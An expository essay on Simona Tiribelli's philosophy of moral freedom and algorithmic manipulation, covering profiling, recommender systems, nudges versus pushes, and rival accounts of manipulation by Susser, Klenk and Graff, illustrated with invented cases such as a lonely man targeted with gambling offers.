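# Simona Tiribelli on digital manipulation, nudging and online influence

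## Tiribelli's work and her idea of free choice online

Simona Tiribelli is a moral philosopher who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she has been a tenure-track assistant professor of ethics at the University of Macerata, in Italy, since November 2024. Much of her work examines how people's freedom to choose is affected when software selects what they see, such as which news story comes first, which video plays next, and which products, diets or political messages appear unrequested. Companies use this software to predict what each user will do and to act on the prediction, usually for profit. Many critics describe the result as manipulation. Tiribelli first asks what conditions any choice must meet to be free, and then whether profiling and recommendation leave those conditions in place.

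### How the work developed

Tiribelli (2021) develops the account at length in *Moral Freedom*, her doctoral thesis at Macerata. She defines moral freedom as the freedom to choose and act as a moral agent, and so to form over time a moral identity that is genuinely one's own. This identity consists of the values and commitments a person lives by. The thesis treats the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the profiles of millions of Facebook users to influence their votes, as the turning point in public concern. Tiribelli argues that people had previously worried about inferences from personal data mainly in connection with advertising, and the proposed remedies were privacy rules and consumer protection. Once elections were involved, freedom of choice itself seemed threatened.

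Tiribelli's book on the same argument, *Moral Freedom in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the challenge that machine learning poses to moral freedom. It appeared in 2021 and again, from Mimesis International, in 2022. The most concise version is her Italian journal article *Oltre la privacy informazionale* ("Beyond Informational Privacy", 2022). She continued the theme in *Libertà morale e intelligenza artificiale* (2024) and also applied it to medicine. Tiribelli (2023), in *The AI Ethics Principle of Autonomy in Health Recommender Systems*, and Tiribelli and Calvaresi (2024), in *Rethinking Health Recommender Systems for Active Aging*, ask what respect for autonomy requires of software that suggests exercise, meals or treatment to older people.

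In *Who Decides What Online and Beyond*, Tiribelli (2023) complained that the debate had treated the effect of predictive software on choice mostly as manipulation or a breach of privacy, and had hardly examined freedom of choice for its own sake. More recently, she has used the word "manipulation" in her own titles. The University of Macerata's staff page, *Simona Tiribelli*, lists a 2025 literature review, written with Davide Calvaresi and others, on computational persuasion, meaning software that tries to change what people believe or do. It also lists a 2025 conference paper on explainability (a system's capacity to give users reasons they can understand for its output) as a safeguard against manipulative AI, and a 2026 chapter on "epistemic manipulation" and deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings that pass for real ones. Benedetta Giovanola, one of her two co-authors on that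 chapter, supervised the thesis.

### What a free choice requires

Tiribelli takes her conditions from the long philosophical debate on free choice, where she finds fair agreement, though not unanimity, on two requirements. The person must have alternatives, so that they could do something other than what they do, and they must control the motives of their choice. Medieval philosophers called these *libertas indifferentiae* and *libertas spontaneitatis*, and Descartes, Hobbes and Hume inherited them. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has alternatives but no control over what settles the decision, and someone who acts under compulsion also lacks that control.

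Political philosophers reach a similar view from a different starting point. Tiribelli's example in the thesis is Joseph Raz, who in the 1980s described the autonomous person as having the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. On Raz's account, manipulation can spoil a choice even when the person has plenty of options.

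Tiribelli calls these two conditions, alternatives and control, necessary but not sufficient, yet she often states them with the phrase "if and only if", which would make them sufficient as well. She means the weaker claim, since she writes in a footnote to the thesis that whether the two together are enough for freedom is a further and more controversial question. Her account can therefore be used to show that a choice is unfree if it lacks alternatives or control, but not to show that a choice with both is free.

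She also takes no position in the thesis on whether the will is free in a world governed by physical law, or whether such freedom is compatible with determinism. Her subject is how people exercise choice in practice, and in the Italian article she points to Kant's distinction between practical freedom, which people know through experience, and transcendental freedom. This approach seems right for her purpose. If determinism is true, it applies equally to a person browsing a library and a person scrolling through a feed, so it cannot explain what is wrong with the feed. But she borrows the requirement that people have alternatives without defending it against philosophers who reject it. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be morally responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise. She lists his paper in the thesis but does not pursue the dispute.

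### Options and motives made of information

Tiribelli thinks both conditions, which come from a world of physical acts and face-to-face pressure, need restating now that almost everything reaches people as data. She starts from the idea that information describes something and also carries values, beliefs and preferences that can give somebody a reason to act. A news item about a strike, for example, reports the strike and may also open the possibility of joining it. She therefore counts any available information about oneself, other people or the world as an option if it can open up a course of action or inform the decision to take it. Having alternatives online means having access to enough of these informational options.

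Tiribelli requires the options to be heterogeneous as well as numerous enough, meaning that they must embody different beliefs, values and ways of living. Twenty articles that share one outlook give a reader very little to choose between. In the thesis she speaks of *morally* heterogeneous options, because people form their own idea of the good by encountering several. She grants that nobody has ever chosen from an unlimited range, since education, place and culture always narrow it. She asks for a "sufficient" level of variety but does not put a figure on it, which leaves much to judgement in each case.

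Tiribelli understands control over motives as reflective endorsement. A person examines what is moving her to act, then accepts it as her own reason, rejects it or revises it. In the 2023 health paper, Tiribelli links this to what liberal philosophers call the endorsement constraint, the principle that others respect a person's autonomy only if she can embrace, reject or change what guides her choices. A piece of information starts out as a potential motive and becomes the person's own when she endorses it on reflection.

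Two points make this standard easier to meet, even though people rarely reflect before making small everyday choices. Tiribelli usually writes of what a person *can* endorse, which suggests that a habitual choice may meet the standard if the person was in a position to question it. The thesis also reports the philosopher Will Kymlicka's reply to critics of liberalism, that autonomy only requires people to reflect on their attachments piecemeal, not all at once. The health papers add that people come to find things meaningful through their relations with others, and that they need recognition from others to have the confidence to act on their values.

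### How profiling and personalization work

Software can affect both conditions because it handles the information that options and motives come from. Tiribelli describes this process in two stages. Predictive profiling infers who a user is and what she will probably do. Personalization then selects and arranges what she sees to fit that profile.

Suppose a woman opens a video platform to find out how to cook lentils. The platform holds three sorts of data on her. She *provided* some, such as her age and city, when she signed up and ticked the consent box. The platform *observed* more as she used the service, such as her searches, the videos she finished and the time of day she watched. It *inferred* the rest by correlating her data with large sets of other people's, and may now classify her as a person on a tight budget who is losing interest in meat. She never told the platform either of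 these things and may not know that it has recorded them. Tiribelli stresses that people are little aware of observed and inferred data because they aren't involved in producing it.

The inference usually comes from machine learning. The designers set a goal, and the program searches the data for patterns that help reach it, rather than following rules written in advance. On commercial platforms, the goal tends to be more clicks on whatever earns the provider money. The resulting profile is a guess about the user that places them in a group of people who seem to behave alike.

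Recommender systems, the programs that suggest items to users, rely mainly on two techniques. Content-based filtering suggests items similar to those a user has already chosen, so a woman who watched a lentil recipe gets more recipes with lentils. Collaborative filtering, as Tiribelli and Calvaresi describe it, estimates the rating she would give to something she has not seen from the ratings of people who resemble her. In its simplest form, the estimate is a weighted average. If one viewer has a similarity of 0.9 to her and gave a video about fasting 5 out of 5, and another has a similarity of 0.6 and gave it 2, the estimate is (0.9 × 5 + 0.6 × 2) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 3.8. That may be high enough for the system to show her the video, even though she has never searched for fasting. Many systems combine the two techniques, and some add explicit knowledge about the subject, which is common in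 health software.

Filtering determines which items she sees, and ranking determines their order. A sponsored meal kit can appear above a free recipe that answers her question better, because relevance counts only as far as it serves the platform's goal. Recommendations may also follow her beyond the search, as pop-ups or "watch next" suggestions. The system collects data from each of her responses. If she ignores the meal kit and clicks on the fasting video late at night, it has evidence about which of her inferred traits move her to act, and it can adjust what it shows her next.

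*Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which cites Tiribelli's health work, raises the possibility that recommendations are just an online equivalent of word of mouth, and adds that suggestions in line with a person's real interests might even strengthen her autonomy. That sounds plausible for the lentil recipes. The comparison is weaker for the feedback loop, since a friend does not normally test thousands of suggestions on people of the same type and keep the ones that produce clicks. Tiribelli claims only that these techniques can damage the conditions of free choice. She calls the limit they may set on a person's options an epistemological constraint, and the limit they may set on endorsement a practical constraint.

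### Why control over data is not enough

The usual remedy for these problems is informational privacy, which gives people control over their personal data. It rests on a view that Tiribelli associates with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, that people are in some sense constituted by their information, so violating their information violates them. She accepts much of this and wants to keep privacy protections, but she argues on both practical and philosophical grounds that they secure neither of the two conditions.

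In practice, a person cannot control information she did not supply. The woman in the example could delete her viewing history, but the link between lentils and fasting came from other viewers, and a few new clicks would place her in the same group again. Apparently neutral data can also act as a proxy for a legally protected characteristic, such as ethnicity. In Tiribelli's mental health example, a system can correlate the time people spend on social networks with the content they watch there and produce the category "group of sad people". It need not use the label "depression", which would count as health data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Because no term in the inference refers to an illness, she argues, it often escapes the law's protection.

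Her philosophical argument would hold even if a court disagreed with her about the label or lawmakers closed the gap. Data protection governs the information that flows from a person, whereas her conditions concern the information that reaches them and what they can do with it. A platform could hold its data lawfully, with every user's consent, and still show each of them a narrow range of options. Ticking a box may give consent legal force, but it does not guarantee the inner consent by which someone takes a piece of information as a true motive for acting. Tiribelli (2022) draws this related distinction between legal and inner consent in *Moral and Legal Autonomy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, written with G. Riva.

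Tiribelli observes, for example, that the health app industry tends to equate autonomy with informational self-determination, assuming that people govern themselves better when they have more data about their health and more control over it. But an app that prescribes five meals and 10,000 steps a day to everyone may suit a user who is observing Ramadan very badly, even if she has complete control over her records, because the advice conflicts with commitments she has endorsed. Tiribelli still keeps some of the language of privacy, and in the 2021 edition of her book she proposes a "moral privacy" that would protect people's capacity to become the moral agents they want to be.

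### Nudge, persuasion, coercion, manipulation

Four terms for influence recur in this literature. A nudge steers choice by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them or significantly changing the incentives. Persuasion is an attempt to induce someone to believe or do something while leaving her freedom of choice intact, and Tiribelli and Calvaresi use this condition to distinguish it from illegitimate kinds of influence. Coercion uses force or threats to constrain what someone chooses. Manipulation, on one common understanding, influences a person by getting around her judgement, for example by deceiving her or exploiting a weakness.

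That last definition is disputed, and so is its application to software. Tiribelli reports that writers such as Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum regard algorithmic systems as tools of manipulation, while others, such as James Williams, think they only have the power to persuade. She distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by placing it among the influences that undermine freedom of choice. This does not settle the dispute, because coercion also undermines freedom of choice, and neither the Italian article nor the health papers give necessary and sufficient conditions for distinguishing manipulation from coercion.

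## Judging whether an online influence is manipulative

Tiribelli describes how profiling and recommendation can spoil a choice, and she gives enough detail to build a checklist for recognising manipulation, though she doesn't offer one herself. The five questions below, and their order, are a reconstruction based on her Italian article and her thesis. They start with the system, move to what the person sees, and end with the person's own deliberation.

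1. Who set the goal the system pursues, and does the user share it?
2. What has the system inferred about her, and can she find out?
3. Are the options it shows her different enough to be real alternatives?
4. Does the content work on a vulnerability, a trauma or a bias?
5. Can she still examine her motive before she acts?

A worrying answer about the goal or the profile is a reason to look further, but it does not settle whether the influence is manipulative. Free choice requires that a person have alternatives and control her motives. The question about options tests the first condition, and the questions about vulnerability and motive test the second.

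### Other people's goals and hidden profiles

A commercial platform's goal may come from its owner or, as Tiribelli notes, from a client who pays for access to its users. It is not wrong in itself for someone other than the user to set the goal. A physiotherapist also sets goals for a patient, who usually shares them. The problem arises when the platform's goal differs from the user's and the user does not notice.

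An example in Tiribelli's thesis shows how easily this happens. A group of friends want a quiet place to talk, so they search the travel site TripAdvisor for "snack". Each of them starts comparing pictures of food and drink, though none of them had felt hungry. They assume the list shows every place they could go. While they look at their phones, they miss the park across the street, where a band is playing, and a café that serves coffee and cake. They are now asking which restaurant has the best photographs instead of where they can talk.

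People can allow for a salesman's bias because they know he wants to sell something, but they cannot allow for the influence of a profile they never see. Trade secrecy or complex software often hides both the profile and the reasons for it. In *Libertà morale e intelligenza artificiale*, Tiribelli argues that algorithms can "silently affect" the preconditions of moral freedom. Because a user may still feel free, Tiribelli writes of "(supposedly) free choices" in *Who Decides What Online and Beyond*.

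Providers reply that an accurate profile helps users by selecting what they would have chosen themselves with enough time. Tiribelli takes this seriously in her thesis, where she calls such selection a "moral interference" because it follows the person's own values. It is still an interference, in her view, because it shuts out other values. When the profile is wrong, she calls the interference immoral. In her example, software refuses a woman credit because most of her online friends have low credit scores. The woman loses the money for a house or her children's university fees, and she cannot contest the inference because she does not know about it. The refusal is plainly unfair, but it would be odd to call it manipulation, since it does not act on her motives.

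### The epistemological constraint

When software selects which options a person sees, it also limits what she can base her motives on. Tiribelli calls this limit epistemological because it directly affects what the person knows and only indirectly affects what she does.

Collaborative filtering tends to show similar things to people with similar profiles. The activist Eli Pariser called the result a "filter bubble", and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes of "echo chambers". Tiribelli worries that a person inside one meets fewer people, practices and opinions unlike her own, and so has less to test her values against. Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever supports an existing view, already makes people less critical among those who agree with them. Tiribelli and Calvaresi add that people may adapt their preferences to the options a recommender has selected for them. A person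 may therefore sincerely want what she chose even though she had little say in forming that preference.

Every platform has to leave things out, and the thesis cites research in which more information improves decisions only up to a point, then makes them worse. The filtering needs to preserve the differences that are relevant to the choice, so even a short list can serve a worried patient well if it includes a private clinic, a public hospital and a patients' charity.

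Tiribelli does not say directly whether a narrow range of options amounts to manipulation, but most of what she writes suggests that it does not. In the thesis she calls the limit on options a "soft" constraint, because people can refuse everything on the screen or act against their own preferences. She compares it to growing up in a racist family, which makes someone more likely to become racist but does not determine it. If it did, she argues, moral progress would be hard to explain. She allows that algorithmic narrowing may differ from the influence of family and upbringing mainly in degree. The Italian article adds that life offline still brings unexpected meetings that can widen a person's view.

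If free choice requires alternatives, a person who has none is unfree however carefully she reflects, so the word "soft" fits only as long as she can reach other options with reasonable effort. On this reading, narrowing someone's options reduces her freedom by degrees but is not in itself manipulation. It can still be part of a manipulation, for instance when a shop removes the cheaper product a customer was about to buy, hides the removal and steers her to a more expensive one. Philosophers disagree about whether hiding the removal is enough to make this manipulative.

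### The comparison with newspapers and television

Editors also choose which stories people see, and broadcasters promote some products and ways of life over others. Tiribelli considers in a footnote whether personalization adds anything new. One answer, from Floridi, is that people watch television but live inside the online world. She used this comparison in her thesis, but in the later article she admits that it does not answer the objection. Someone who watches one partisan channel every day for years may end up just as closed to other views.

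She also replies, following the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, that only algorithms can currently predict what will trigger a response in a particular person and choose that person's options accordingly. A television channel, by contrast, broadcasts the same bulletin to everyone watching. She adds, drawing on Sunstein and the philosopher Mitch Parsell, that although life offline does not guarantee variety, it is very hard to exclude the new and the unexpected from it so systematically and on such a scale.

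The point about individual prediction is more convincing, but it does not quite answer the objection. Although software can target a person's weak spots in a way a broadcaster cannot, this does not show that her feed is narrower than a partisan channel, or than the only newspaper on sale in a small town fifty years ago. The point about exclusion does concern narrowness, but it depends on how uniform people's feeds are, which is an empirical question. The objection therefore has some force against the epistemological constraint and very little against the practical one.

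### From nudge to push

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the nudge famous with the example of a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Several writers describe online recommendations as nudges too. In the thesis, Tiribelli objects to this for several reasons. Filtering removes some options altogether, while the cafeteria still offers the cake. Thaler and Sunstein had in mind institutions that serve people's long-term well-being, but recommenders serve third parties who want immediate clicks. The influence is also constant and hard to notice, because people usually think of the technology as neutral and attribute its effects to their own behaviour.

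Her point about goals is weaker than the others. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till to raise its profits uses the same technique as the cafeteria, and it seems more natural to call that a bad nudge than to deny that it is a nudge. A push differs from both cases in its effect on reflection.

A push, in Tiribelli's sense, is persistent and aimed at something sensitive in the person, such as an illness, a trauma or a fear. The system has learned from earlier responses which of these the person reacts to. Tiribelli draws on psychology's distinction between primary and secondary emotions. Primary emotions, such as fear, anger and disgust, are instinctive, and adults share them with young children and animals. Secondary emotions, such as guilt and pride, require some awareness and socialization. Content that sets off a primary emotion can produce a response before the person has examined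 it.

This is the practical constraint, which the thesis calls "hard" because it acts directly on the choice. In the Italian article, Tiribelli describes it as a change from motive to cause. Information that might have given the person a reason, which she could accept or reject, instead brings about her action. Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, hold that a person's reasons are themselves causes of what she does, but the contrast still holds if "cause" here means an influence that works without the person examining it.

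For the same reason, content that works on a vulnerability is not necessarily manipulative. A photograph of a damaged lung may frighten a smoker, who then thinks about it for a week and decides to quit smoking. The photograph worked on her fear but left her able to judge whether the fear was justified.

The thesis also describes a case of influence that is much harder to defend. A woman who knows that her anorexia is a serious illness is recovering through small daily choices, such as no longer counting calories or looking at pictures of very thin models. But her clicks mark her as interested in losing weight, and companies that sell diet products pay to reach such people, so she keeps seeing diet foods and thin models. The profile may be correct about her illness, but it leaves out her commitment to getting better. Its accuracy does not justify using it to revive a motive she has rejected.

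### A search for cancer symptoms

In Tiribelli's main example, someone searches online for the symptoms of cancer, and her phone has also recorded a visit to a hospital. The system compares these data with those of similar users and labels her as ill, or at least as interested in the illness. She may only have been visiting a friend, but suppose she is ill and has begun treatment. A recommender set to maximize clicks now sends her content on every connected device, interrupting her podcasts, videos and driving. The content's sponsors may include drug companies, insurers, private hospitals, foundations for experimental research and associations opposed to medical treatment. She sees some content that shows a patient undergoing therapy and some about refusing care, and she eventually gives up her treatment.

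This could happen even if nobody intends harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system tests two pages about chemotherapy on 1,000 views each. A neutral page that explains the treatment gets 20 clicks, and a page with a frightening photograph gets 50. A system that maximizes clicks will then show the frightening page, because the number of readers who abandon their treatment does not enter the calculation. Tiribelli writes in the thesis that the output is morally neutral for the recommender, but not for the person who receives it.

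Most of the questions have clear answers in this case. The platform and its sponsors set the goal, and the patient cannot see the profile. The sponsors are varied, but the system chose all their content for its power to attract her, and she may never see a plain explanation of her treatment. The content appeals to her fear. It remains uncertain whether she can still examine her motive.

Tiribelli thinks the patient may lose this ability. In the thesis version of the example, the patient values life and opposes assisted suicide on moral grounds. The images then raise an emotion that suspends her judgement, and she makes a decision she had previously ruled out. This is open to doubt, because a click takes a second, whereas giving up cancer treatment usually takes days or weeks and involves conversations with doctors and family. The high click rate is evidence that the photograph caught people's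 attention, but not that it decided anyone's treatment. The example is most plausible if the patient keeps seeing the content, so that her fear has no time to subside.

The outcome is not enough to judge whether an influence is manipulative either. Another patient might read the same pages, weigh the side effects against her chances and stop treatment for reasons she fully accepts. One could distinguish the two patients by asking whether each would stand by her motive after learning why the content had reached her. Tiribelli does not propose this test, but it fits her idea of endorsement.

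Tiribelli allows for both accidental and designed cases. The example with invented numbers is accidental. Designed cases include a drug company that targets psychiatric patients to sell more antidepressants, and a political party that exploits personal events in voters' lives to change their views. Because Tiribelli looks at people's control over their motives, the loss of freedom can be the same in both kinds of case. Her account leaves open whether manipulation requires somebody who intends it, and so whether the accidental case counts as manipulation.

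### Reminders and legitimate persuasion

By contrast, suppose a patient agrees with her doctor to take a tablet at eight each evening, and a reminder app on her phone sounds a plain alert at that time. The goal is hers, she supplied the data, and she can ignore the alert or switch it off. It interrupts her every day, perhaps on several devices, but persistence alone does not turn a recommendation into a push. The judgement would change if the app sent her a picture of a stroke patient whenever she was ten minutes late.

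Under the distinction Tiribelli and Calvaresi draw in their 2024 paper, the plain reminder counts as persuasion because it leaves the patient's freedom of choice intact. They write that persuasion changes how choices are arranged by providing alternatives known in advance, and possibly more of them. Designers of health recommenders mostly write persuasive strategies as explicit rules, which gives them more control over the process. The distinction gives designers something to aim for, but to classify a hard case, one must first use the five questions to determine whether the person's freedom is intact.

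Tiribelli and Calvaresi note that people may knowingly give up some autonomy in exchange for the benefits of a recommender. A smoker might ask an app to press her hard whenever she craves a cigarette, thereby endorsing the pressure in advance. But they also warn that older people who take part in stop-smoking campaigns on social media are extremely vulnerable emotionally, and so exposed to manipulation or coercion. Someone who agrees to get help with smoking has not agreed to every method of helping her, let alone to the use of the same data to sell her something.

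### Deepfakes and false information

The five questions do not fully cover a kind of influence that Tiribelli has addressed more recently. In 2026 Giovanola, Ermanno Petrocchi and Tiribelli published an ethical analysis of deepfakes, which the University of Macerata lists under the title *GenAI and Epistemic Manipulation*. The phrase "epistemic manipulation" suggests interference with what people believe and how they come to believe it. This can happen without a profile or a narrowed feed, since one fabricated video of a politician can mislead every viewer in the same way. It can also happen when people have time to reflect. A voter may think calmly about the video for a week, conclude that the politician is corrupt and endorse that as her reason for voting against him. The questions about profiles, options and reflection might reveal no problem, even though her choice rests on a falsehood.

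The thesis contains the start of a reply, since Tiribelli writes that false, partial or manipulated information may make people's choices less consistent with their moral commitments. To cover deepfakes, the list would also need a question about whether the content is what it appears to be.

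## Checking the judgement against rival accounts and evidence

In an invented case, Paolo moves to a new city for work and knows nobody there. In the evenings he scrolls through a social media feed, slowing down at photographs of other people's parties. The software that orders the feed is designed only to increase clicks on adverts. By trial and error, it detects that users who behave like Paolo click on gambling offers shortly before midnight. It shows him more of them, and after some weeks he is betting most nights. No employee decided to target lonely people, and Paolo's profile doesn't contain the word "lonely".

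On Tiribelli's account, Paolo may well have lost some freedom of choice, because the offers work on his loneliness before he has examined it. Philosophers disagree about whether this also counts as manipulation.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives an influential definition of manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting her. The weak points include biases that most people share, such as following the crowd, and an individual's own fears, hopes and money troubles.

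Their reason is that persuasion and coercion are both open. Someone who gives in to a threat knows what moved her and resents the threat, whereas someone who discovers she was manipulated feels "played" because she did not understand her own motives when she acted. People do not feel manipulated by everything around them because they can allow for the influences they know about.

Paolo sees the offers but not why they come at midnight rather than at lunchtime, so the influence is covert in the relevant sense. The technique is also plausible. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, according to which the company could detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts at them, but did not deny that it could.

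In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk objects that some manipulation is completely open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She can see that he wants her to feel guilty, but she still cancels. Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more baby adverts as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, yet she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

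Susser and colleagues suspect that in open guilt trips the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. In their view, we might still call such a person manipulative, but strictly speaking he succeeds in manipulating only when his target is unaware of what he is doing. This reply works for a guilt trip that fails, but it is less convincing for Janice's father, who gets what he wants without hiding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the similar example of a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

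Klenk also thinks the hiddenness condition puts responsibility in the wrong place. If a buyer sees through a car salesman's appeal to his pride, the salesman has not manipulated him on this definition, even though he did what he would have done to a less alert customer. Policymakers might then prefer educating the public to restraining companies. In Paolo's case, the company would no longer be manipulating him once he understood a label explaining that he gets these offers because he uses the app late at night, even if he went on betting.

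Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. Careless influence can still be precisely engineered. The gambling feed easily fits this definition, provided that somebody counts as having the aim. But so do parents who hurry a small child along, and so does much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this because he uses the word neutrally and treats the wrongness of manipulation as a separate question. The drawback is that calling Paolo's feed manipulative no longer shows that anything is wrong with it.

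Tiribelli stresses how hard algorithmic influence is to notice, which makes her view seem close to that of Susser and colleagues. But her practical constraint depends on whether a person can examine and reject his motive. Paolo might read the label, understand it perfectly and still tap the offer because he cannot bear the quiet. He would then lack control of his motive although nothing was hidden. On this reading, which goes beyond what she says, hiddenness is a common cause of losing control but not part of what losing control is. She can therefore agree with Klenk about Zaire, if the adverts did take away Zaire's ability to judge her own doubts.

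### Must someone intend it?

Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that the lack of an identifiable intention is a serious obstacle to calling such feeds manipulative. On standard accounts, whether something counts as manipulation depends partly on the manipulator's state of mind. Robert Noggle holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of standards the manipulator accepts. Marcia Baron describes manipulativeness as a vice, a tendency to steer other people too much or towards the wrong ends.

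There is a good reason to include the influencer's state of mind in an account of manipulation. Graff imagines that Alice feels insecure after looking at her friends' party photographs, and Brandon happens to message her at that moment to suggest a concert. Her mood may distort her answer, but Brandon has not manipulated her, because he did not know how she felt.

A social media company is harder to judge. Philosophers dispute whether a company can intend anything beyond what its members intend, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of its aims. An organisation can also cause harm that no single employee could have foreseen but that the organisation as a whole could have. Whether software has intentions is also highly controversial.

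Graff considers a solution that Pepp and co-authors proposed in 2022. They ask what explains the influence instead of what anyone was thinking. Something counts as manipulation only if it happens partly *because* it tends to have that influence. Brandon would have sent his message whatever Alice's mood, whereas the midnight offers are in Paolo's feed because people like him click on them. Graff thinks this is progress, but objects that the outputs of a complex learning system are often impossible to explain. This objection seems hasty, because the training goal already explains the offers in outline, and Graff relies on such an explanation when he describes his own example. His objection is stronger on the details. Click data alone may not show whether the offers work through loneliness, boredom or a long-standing love of football, and the case is much more troubling if they work through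 loneliness.

The mental requirement may also be weaker than the obstacle suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Baron's later view that it is enough to want a certain result and to be reckless about how one gets it. Managers who demand more clicks and never check where the clicks come from might meet that condition.

Graff's own proposal avoids the dispute. On his "autonomy risk view", online influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain, unless something outweighs the wrong. He compares it to negligence. If a building collapses on its tenants because the housing company neglected it, the company's precise intentions hardly matter. People can also show that someone wrongly exposed them to asbestos without proving that it caused a particular cancer. Similarly, Paolo would not have to prove that any one bet was not really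 his own choice.

Graff uses autonomy to mean that a person can act for reasons that really favour the action and fit his wider commitments. The fun of a bet may be a reason of sorts to place it. But if Paolo had decided to spend his evenings and spare money on a language course, an offer that arrives in a passing mood can make betting look more attractive than it would the next morning. One bet makes little difference to his autonomy, but a long run of them can end up replacing the course.

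Tiribelli also starts from the effect on the chooser, so she does not have to prove wrongful intent. But this avoids the problem of intention partly by shifting the question from manipulation to lost autonomy. She can show that Paolo has lost control of a choice, but he could lose the same control through grief or drink without anybody manipulating him. To show manipulation, she needs to link the loss to the system. The condition from Pepp and co-authors could supply that link, since the offers are there because they produce this response. Without some such addition, Graff's neutrality about the word "manipulation" is safer. The word matters more where a law forbids manipulation by name.

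Graff also raises a difficulty for reflective endorsement. He notes that a person's attitudes may agree with one another and still all result from manipulation or oppression, as with a wife brought up to want only what her husband wants. After a year, Paolo might think of himself as a gambler and sincerely approve of being one. If endorsement were enough, he would count as free. Tiribelli can answer that she also requires varied options. A man who has seen little except betting has had few other ways of life to compare it with, though this answer works only if feeds do narrow what people see.

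### Is bypassing reflection what makes it wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories of manipulation into those based on bypassing reason, on trickery and on pressure. Tiribelli's practical constraint belongs in the first group and shares its main difficulty. If "bypassing" means that no deliberation takes place, the theory fits subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but hardly any everyday manipulation. If it means any non-rational influence, the theory also counts dressing well for a job interview and graphic warnings about texting while driving as manipulation.

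Paolo thinks as he reads the offers, compares the bonuses and types in his card number, but he has not thought about why he wants to bet. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's reasoning to stop them responding properly to their reasons. His account, which the encyclopedia also covers, fits Paolo's case better. Tiribelli can accept it because endorsement concerns the motive, and a person can reason carefully about which bet to place without questioning his motive for betting.

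The dispute over nudges raises a similar point, that having to influence people somehow does not justify every way of doing it. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Some defenders of nudging say that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a passenger on a crowded subway train, who is bound to bump into people but is not entitled to bump a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview. A platform could likewise argue that something has to come first in the feed, but that would not justify putting first whatever works best on a lonely man.

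It is also doubtful that lost autonomy is the only thing wrong with manipulation. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The manipulation supports a choice she made autonomously, yet it would have been better to help her without it. A charity that sent Paolo frightening pictures of ruined gamblers at midnight would raise the same doubt.

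In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that one person can wrong another while openly giving her genuine reasons, which she recognises and acts on. They discuss a politician who talks about jobs to conservative workers and about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group, leaving out whatever would lose him votes with each. He may mislead his listeners and treat them as tools without saying anything false. A bookmaker could do much the same by sending Paolo accurate details of a welcome bonus and never mentioning how much customers usually lose. As with a deepfake, time to reflect would not protect Paolo, although Tiribelli's demand for varied information might.

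Marin (2024), in *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, replies to Mitchell and Douglas that the environment is at fault. Her example is someone looking for a healthier diet who finds two camps, each supported by scientific studies. She cannot judge between them, so she may be persuaded by whichever reaches her first. Ranking therefore matters even when every item is reasonable. Holmen (2023), in *Is it getting too personal?*, argues that personalized adverts threaten consumers' autonomy no more than generic ones. If so, a billboard for the same bookmaker opposite Paolo's flat would be just as bad. This is hard to accept for the midnight offers because, unlike a billboard, they can be timed to reach him when he is miserable.

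Sofia Bonicalzi, Mario De Caro and Benedetta Giovanola are more cautious about the threat. In *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* they distinguish between governing oneself and having the right to be treated as someone who can. If Paolo recognises the offers as bait and scrolls past, he still governs himself, but the company may have violated his right by treating him as something to exploit. Tiribelli's account does not obviously cover this failed attempt, because it is about what happens to the chooser.

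They also deny that a recommendation threatens autonomy merely because someone would not otherwise have acted on it, and worry instead about systems that override people's needs through manipulation or deception. Psychologists have found that even trivial features of a situation can affect people's choices, so an ideal of wholly independent reflection would condemn nearly everything people do. Another objection is that perhaps Paolo's evenings were never very reflective to begin with. Graff answers a similar objection by treating autonomy as a matter of degree, so that critics need to show only that the feed is likely to leave users substantially less autonomous than they would otherwise be, which is a factual question.

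### Does personalization narrow what people see?

The way recommenders work gives some support to the worry about narrowing. Designers mostly reward them for predicting what a user will choose, and *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reports that designers often neglect whether the recommendations offer anything new or any alternatives. This training does not particularly favour showing Paolo an evening class he might enjoy if he is more likely to choose a poker advert.

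Personalization can also widen a person's choices. Collaborative filtering may show people things they would never have searched for, and the gambling offers were new to Paolo. A proper test would randomly assign people to a personalized or an unpersonalized feed and compare the variety of views and activities they encounter, on and off the platform. Without such a test of the feed in question, it is safer to treat the epistemological constraint as a risk of certain designs than as a general effect of personalization.

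### Can targeting set off a choice?

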